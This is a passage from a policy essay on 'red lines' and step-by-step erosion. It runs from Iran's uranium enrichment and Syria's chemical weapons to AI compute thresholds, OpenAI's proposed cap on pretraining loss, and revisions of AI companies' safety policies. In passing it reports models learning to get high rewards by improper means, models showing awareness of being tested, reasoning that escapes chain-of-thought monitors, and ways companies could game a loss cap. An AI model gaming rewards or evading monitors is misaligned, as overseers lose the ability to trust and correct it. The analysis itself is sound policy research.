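| April 2021 | 60% | 97% | More condemnation, while the talks continued |

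The third column applies the standard formula for separative work, the effort of sorting uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. To turn a mass F of raw material into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The column compares the work needed to bring the same quantity of uranium-235 to each level, assuming that 0.3 per cent of the waste is uranium-235.

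Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than half the work needed to reach 90 per cent, even though the two percentages look far apart. Going from 20 to 60 per cent adds only about 8 percentage points of that work, though it looks like Iran's largest step. A line on a continuous scale can therefore seem to leave a wide margin of safety when most of the work is done before the line is reached. This made the limit on Iran's stockpile at least as important as the limit on its enrichment level.

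By mid-May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms is in theory enough for one bomb if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and UN sanctions returned in September.

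The attack came four years after Iran had last raised its enrichment level. Israel justified it by citing Iran's growing stockpile and alleged work on a weapon, so it was responding to the accumulation rather than any single step. As in Cuba, the side taking the small steps seems to have misjudged how much its opponents would tolerate. The 3.67 per cent limit did little to help either side judge this, partly because they disagreed about whether it still applied. Iran could argue that the Americans had broken the deal first.

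In May 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff returned to the original line of zero enrichment, saying that the United States could not allow Iran even a 1 per cent enrichment capability. That line was as clear as it had been in 2006, but Iran had been enriching uranium for about nineteen years, so the United States now had to compel it to stop.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that the United States would see a red line crossed if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons were moved around or used in Syria's civil war. His wording set the line at an unspecified quantity. Most people remember a simpler rule, that Syria must not use chemical weapons. Any use at all would break that rule, and it had decades of international law behind it.

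The difference soon became important. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. By June the White House was confident of this and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. In response, it promised the opposition more military support. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, though some other governments' estimates were in the hundreds. Smaller attacks had come before Ghouta, although it is remembered as the sudden crossing of a clear line.

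Obama decided to strike. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later he announced that he would ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, and by June 2014 an international operation had removed its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

Whether the red line failed depends on what it was for. The expected strike never came, but the threat of one helped remove far more chemical weapons than a few days of bombing probably could have. The success was incomplete, because Syrian forces turned to chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the operation had not removed, and used sarin again in April 2017 in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Within days, President Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airbase.

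### Are sharp lines only conventions?

A sceptic could object that many of these differences of kind are less natural than they look. In August 1945, two American officers working in a hurry from a small map chose the 38th parallel as a dividing line in Korea. If armies can come to recognise an arbitrary circle of latitude as a line, a round number should be able to serve as one too.

Schelling accepted much of this. He thought nuclear weapons were a separate category in limiting war mainly because tradition treated them as one. No state has used one in war since 1945, a record he called "an asset to be treasured" in a 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966). He also thought bargainers were drawn to round numbers. In his example, a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is inviting buyers to ask for $7.63 off.

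Numerical limits have sometimes restrained states, too. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a picture of a bomb to mark the point where Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for a first weapon. Analysts put this at roughly 240 kilograms of uranium in gas form. Iran kept its stock below that level by converting some of the gas into reactor fuel material, and in November 2013 it agreed to stop enriching to 20 per cent. It may have had other reasons for holding back, and in the meantime it installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Still, the limit mattered to both sides because it was tied to the amount needed for one bomb.

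A number other than zero can become a focal point, but less easily than zero, because there are many round numbers to choose from. Like the crossroads on Schelling's map, each is harder to single out because there are others like it, and a state that gives up one can fall back to another a little further along. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, which makes 20 about as prominent as a number on that scale can be. Iran enriched to about that level in 2010 and went well beyond it in 2021.

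Compliance with a quantitative limit is also harder to measure. The 38th parallel is arbitrary, but both sides can check on a map whether an army has crossed it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a 150-kiloton ceiling for underground nuclear tests, but still spent years arguing about what their instruments showed.

Conventions also take time to form, and people can deliberately weaken them. Isegoria reproduces Schelling's remark that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need. He thought that using nuclear explosives for earthmoving would weaken the distinction too, and that a single use in war might remove the main inhibition. A newly chosen number has no such history to protect it. People also have to recognise a difference of kind for it to hold, but they usually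 need less practice to do so.

### Five tests

These arguments and cases suggest five questions to ask about a proposed line, whether it concerns uranium or AI.

1. *Is the line a matter of yes or no?* "None" is easier to apply than "not much", but only if the people who announce the line keep to it. Obama's few loose words turned a ban into a quantity.

2. *Can outsiders see a crossing?* North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a force of less than a kiloton, and seismic stations in many countries picked it up. Other crossings are visible only while the party under suspicion cooperates. Inspectors could read Iran's enrichment levels from samples, but from February 2021 Iran restricted their access.

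3. *Can someone approach it by degrees?* A line can be a matter of yes or no and still have a long slope leading up to it. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, but Iran did nearly all the work of making bomb material without having one. A line protects best when the positions just short of it are worth little to the slicer.

4. *Can someone cross it by accident?* In early 2023 IAEA inspectors reported finding uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, which was hard to disprove. A defender who cannot rule out accidents has to allow for some, as the 1974 negotiators did, and a prober can then hide within the allowance.

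5. *Do the parties recognise the same line, and will someone respond?* Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries, as Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found. That figure cannot show how much ambiguity raises the risk, since nobody knows how many grey areas states left alone, but it fits the idea that they look for them.

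Someone using salami tactics can also create a grey area. In another of Schelling's puzzles, pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most divided it equally instead. He observed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can try to make it less obvious by finding several definitions for every term.

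A defender may do little even when everyone recognises the line. In 2005 President George W. Bush said that the United States would not tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea, and in June 2006 he called a planned missile launch "unacceptable". North Korea launched the missile on 4 July and tested a nuclear weapon in October. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) observed that the United States had put up with North Korea's nuclear weapons ever since. Nobody doubted that North Korea had crossed both lines, but "unacceptable" did not commit Bush to any specific response.

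## Do limits on training compute or pretraining loss limit capability?

Nobody can measure an AI model's capabilities before the model exists, and tests of finished models are imperfect, so governments and AI companies have looked for limits on quantities that are easier to measure. Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss. Both have generally tracked capability, but a limit on either restrains capability only as long as that continues.

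### What a compute threshold triggers

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. A company whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, and it can change the number without a new law.

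The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration has ended the federal measures that used it. It revoked the 2023 executive order and, in May 2025, dropped a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. Two states now use the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a model above 10^26 to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

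Since these thresholds only decide which models get scrutiny, they fail mainly when a dangerous model falls below the number.

### Six times less compute each year

A developer can build a better model with the same training compute by improving the data, training methods or network design. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first needed a way to measure capability over many years. No single benchmark provides one, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one.

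They therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and about 200 models on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have been run on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The research group Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

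Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute. Each year, developers needed about six times less compute to reach the same capability. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C₀ / 6^t

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed to train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 |
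| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |

The last column is calculated assuming that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If a capability initially requires training compute equal to the American threshold, the requirement falls below the European threshold after about fifteen months.

A developer can also use the gains to get more capability from the same compute. If it keeps training models just under 10^26, then after two years it reaches a capability that would once have taken 3.6 × 10^27. To hold capability steady, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by about 14 per cent every month. Without those cuts, the limit weakens even though nobody changes the number in the statute, which is an unusually pure form of drift.

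The sixfold figure is an average for the most capable models of recent years, and it relies partly on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies used. It is also based on a single number for capability, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The European and Californian thresholds both count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid them just by moving work there from pretraining. But an operation may add more capability in reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to bring better returns than scaling up pretraining. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its o3 model as for the earlier o1, and most of the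 improvement from o1 to o3 seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

Computation at the time of use doesn't count towards the thresholds. Models such as o1 and o3 write out long intermediate working before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, a hundredfold increase in computation per question typically raises such a model's score from about 20 to about 80 per cent, with no change in its training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around ever larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to methods like this.

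Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. Epoch AI also pointed out that training compute is hard to define. For example, a company may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. The European rules count the compute used to generate the data, but it is less clear whether some of the compute used to train the large model should count as well.

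### Claude below the American line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said publicly on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models were among the most capable of their day, and many used considerably less than 10^26. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the news, that the total includes reinforcement learning.

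In that discussion, Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. If they did, Anthropic remains a covered company under SB 53, but the duties that apply to individual models, such as reporting incidents, would not cover its models below the threshold.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports his forecast that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

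Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said relying on the higher threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

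If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress. It may offset less, because efficiency could be rising faster than that. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and if they have overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, the true rate is higher than sixfold.

Smaller training runs would also make an international agreement harder to verify. backslashN pointed out that many proposed agreements depend on monitoring the large computing clusters needed to train dangerous models. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding 29,000 advanced chips in one place, but 800 are much easier to hide.

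Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. Limiting a company's total research compute might therefore slow its research considerably, even if limiting its largest single run did not.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

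A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p_i is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2, or a loss of 0.69, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

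A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, since it needs to store only what it fails to predict. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. Loss should therefore remain informative about capability whatever methods developers use, even if AI systems do most of the development. A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because more efficient pretraining lowers loss without using more compute.

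OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to 机器之心, the company's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and a model it had not released by November scores 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

That window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in about four.

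The window is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. In a passage that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki asks developers to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow the first one.

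Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and for proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

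A limit that is supposed to move needs some protection against moving too easily. The number 0.70 alone provides none, because a model at 0.69 is only slightly better at predicting text. A perplexity of exactly 2 falls inside Pachocki's window and is a round number, but the level of ability it corresponds to depends on how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Capabilities don't provide an obvious stopping place either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

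The milestone would have to provide most of the protection. If developers agree in advance on what they must achieve before passing 0.70, a company can't justify the next step merely by saying that it is small. The milestone would need to be more definite than Pachocki's example, though, because a "successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring could mean a tool that reliably catches misbehaviour or any newer tool.

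### A weaker model with a lower loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to basing a limit on it. The simplest is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

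| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Since lower loss is better, a cap would forbid any loss below a certain number. A cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

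These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 support Pachocki's measure more strongly. 机器之心 gives both loss and capability for seven models from June to November. Ranking them by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by capability. Only Opus 5.5 and an unreleased model from August are out of order. The unreleased model has a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

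Loss therefore seems to track capability well while developers are improving pretraining, but badly while they are improving something else. The most serious problem with the proposal is that a cap on loss would give developers a strong reason to work on something else, so loss may not track capability as well under a cap as it did in 2026.

Kaplan also thinks the shift itself would be dangerous. A company under a cap could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply very heavy reinforcement learning to it. It could even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the cap would not apply. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to try to get a high score by improper means.

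As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models given the same kind of later training. The models with stronger pretraining did better in Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. The comparison doesn't really settle the point, because it varies the strength of pretraining, whereas a cap would lead companies to increase reinforcement learning.

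Pachocki worries that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

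### How much would a cap slow progress?

A cap could miss some progress and still be useful if it slowed the total. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would remain under a cap. His sample contained 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used open-weight models because outsiders can download them and measure their loss directly.

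Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model underneath each one, using text that had appeared after all the models' training data ended. He then fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × (loss) + c × (release date)

where a, b and c are constants that the data determine. The important one is c, which shows how much higher a newer model scores than an older model with the same loss. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 per cent of the pace remained with loss held fixed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 per cent.

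If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. Capability would then rise by about 14 points over two years instead of 27.

Ivanov is unsure that his estimate would carry over to companies under a cap. They would put more money and talent into the methods still open to them, which could make those methods improve faster than they did in his sample. But his estimate could also be too high, because developers of open-weight models often train on the outputs of stronger closed models. Some of the gain he measured at fixed loss may therefore have come from better pretraining of those closed models, and a cap on every developer would reduce that source of gains.

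The average is also a poor measure of what companies could do with the progress that remained. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that later training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They think that researcher could then most likely build still more capable systems despite the cap.

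### The same text in different tokens

Companies would also need to measure loss the same way. Manheim noticed that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token even when they are no better at predicting the text.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the terms −ln p_i add up to 1,200 for each. One model divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,800. The first has a loss of 1,200 / 1,500 = 0.80, and the second has a loss of 1,200 / 1,800 = 0.67. The second would appear to have passed through Pachocki's window, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

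The fix is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.20. Ivanov made this kind of correction. Several defenders of OpenAI's proposal told Manheim that adjusting the figures would not be hard and that Pachocki had not put forward a specific rule. Manheim replied that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

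Losses are also comparable only when they are measured on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's figure of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't show which model is better.

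The philosopher Toby Ord also said that OpenAI's recent improvement may reflect heavier training on code, since its test sample consists of code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters less than one might expect. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of results were closely related. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a test set for all companies to share.

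### Gaming the number and outgrowing it

A shared test set would not stop a company from deliberately making its loss look worse. Ivanov and the AI Futures Project both give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would spot that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones. Without weakening the finished model, a company could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model was trained on. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.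 Manheim is less worried because he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than pretraining loss, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test set would be simple.

Capability can improve without a change in measured compute or loss even when no one is deliberately gaming a limit. OpenAI trained o3 long before anyone proposed a cap, so o3's high capability at a mediocre loss was not an attempt to evade one. Likewise, a company that finds a more efficient training method and stays under 10^26 FLOP has reported its compute honestly.

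The two problems need different remedies. Auditors can look for gaming by inspecting a company's training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. A regulator can then punish the company. Neither an audit nor a penalty helps when the measurement is accurate and the model has become more capable in some other way. The only remedies then are to tighten the limit regularly or add other measurements.

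Some changes would be hard to place in either group. A company might start training models to predict several tokens at once, or switch to text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by gradually refining it. Either change could make its loss hard to compare with earlier figures, but could also be a sensible engineering decision. Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. An auditor who sees one such change faces the same difficulty as someone judging a single revision of a safety policy.

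They also worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that companies discover but can't yet use. A cap on loss would stop a company from training a better pretrained model, but not from researching how to train one. At the rate that Cotra and colleagues measured, a year of such research would lower the achievable loss by about 0.156, almost eight times the width of Pachocki's window. If developers then moved the limit from 0.70 to 0.68, the concession would look small, and a company could immediately use it and press for the next. If the agreement collapsed, the company could make most of the delayed progress in one jump. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement.

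Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour a cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained beforehand, and that lifting the limits gradually might prevent such a burst. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and they hope developers would amend a flawed first standard as they learned. They would support the cap much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, because less unused progress would then build up.

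## Have AI companies moved their own safety thresholds?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since changed their thresholds, how they test for them, or what they must do when a model reaches one. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. A company may loosen a rule because it is deliberately eroding its limits step by step, because it has learned that the rule was wrong, or because it has grown used to breaking it.

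The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people grow used to departures from a rule. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces this process at NASA. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in November 1981. The shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. They came to accept worse damage on later flights in the same way. On a cold morning in January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan concluded that the managers had approved each slightly larger departure through official procedures, without knowingly breaking the rules.

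Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of changes. If a company is learning from evidence, it should be able to name that evidence, and it should tighten its rules as well as loosen them. If it is using salami tactics, it would loosen a rule shortly before the rule would constrain it. If deviance has become normal, the company breaks the rule first, nothing bad happens, and it then changes the rule to match what it did. Timing is ambiguous evidence, though, because a company also examines a threshold most closely when it is about to reach it.

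### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's aimed for every sixfold rise. Such differences are to be expected, because no point on the scale is a natural place to stop and test.

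In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that a full round of tests was not due because the model fell short of the fourfold rise. Yet on an internal coding test, in which a model has to fix or extend real software, it solved 64 per cent of the problems, compared with 38 per cent for its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. Critics asked whether the trigger was set too high if such a jump did not set it off.

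They also disagreed about what the trigger measured. Developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient, to make it cheap to run. Suppose one model is trained this way with three times its predecessor's compute and performs no better. The next uses three times as much again, efficiently, and performs much better. If the company compares each model's compute only with the last one's, neither step reaches the fourfold threshold. If it judges effective compute by performance, the second step counts as ninefold and triggers the tests. Anthropic probably meant something like the performance measure, but outsiders had seen no detailed description of how it calculated effective compute.

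The same release revived an argument about whether Anthropic had once promised not to advance the frontier of AI capability. In a 2023 essay on safety, the company had said it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress, and some people recalled private assurances from its leaders. When an outsider asked directly, Anthropic replied that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it thought Claude 3 had already been noticeably beyond it. The written policy never contained such a promise and tied release to the harm a model could do, regardless of what other companies had released.

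One participant in the argument suggested that Anthropic might sincerely believe it was keeping its word, since each release advanced the frontier only slightly. That would fit the usual meaning of salami tactics, but nobody can show that a line has moved if it was never written down.

### Three days late

The first big revision of Anthropic's policy, version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024. Alongside it, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance that admitted four lapses. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to give the required warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective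 compute below the dangerous level.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It dealt with the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more carefully, and with the others by changing or clarifying the rule. It extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with an informal estimate of how further progress would affect results.

This is the closest match to Vaughan's pattern in the record. After a three-day delay did no harm, Anthropic gave itself three extra months. It said the short interval had pushed staff to run tests often instead of running them well, which is plausible. It also kept the fourfold trigger and disclosed the lapses publicly. The buffer is a worse case. Models were further from danger in 2024, so the fact that a missing buffer did no harm then is poor evidence about whether one would be needed later. Anthropic conceded that precise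 predictions might become necessary.

The same revision changed the threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Reaching it would have automatically required stricter safeguards. The revision made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stricter standard. Anthropic's models were probably not close to the checkpoint, which used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR later estimated that the company's best model of that month had a time horizon of about half an hour. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the 2023 policy had lacked. Because the revision loosened one part of the policy and tightened another, with no model apparently near the checkpoint, it looks more like learning than salami tactics.

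The 2025 revisions came closer to the time when a rule would take effect. In February, Anthropic said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. On 31 March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that belonged to the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds at each upgrade.

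On 14 May Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard. The old text did not require the company to protect its models from theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the new exclusion covered any employee with access to the systems that process the model's weights.

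Anthropic replied, in effect, that the old rule addressed the wrong danger, because many people getting round a public model's restrictions was a likelier biological threat than theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion a year earlier or a month later, and a company using salami tactics would have chosen the same week. On the other hand, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it could no longer rule this out, which is a stricter reading of its rule than it needed to adopt.

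### What if a rival has no such rule?

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the existence of dangerous models from other companies did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one. Anthropic foresaw loosening its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its safety policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that total risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another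 developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly state that it was making an adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

OpenAI was near a threshold when it added this clause. Two months earlier it had said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in July it released its first product under the "High" biological safeguards. I know of no case in which it has invoked the clause to lower a safeguard.

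These clauses rely on the same kind of reasoning as salami tactics, since each company compares its own contribution with the total risk and finds it small. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave four-fifths of the risk in place. If all five reason this way, nobody stops, and the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for the rest.

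### From a promise to a recommendation

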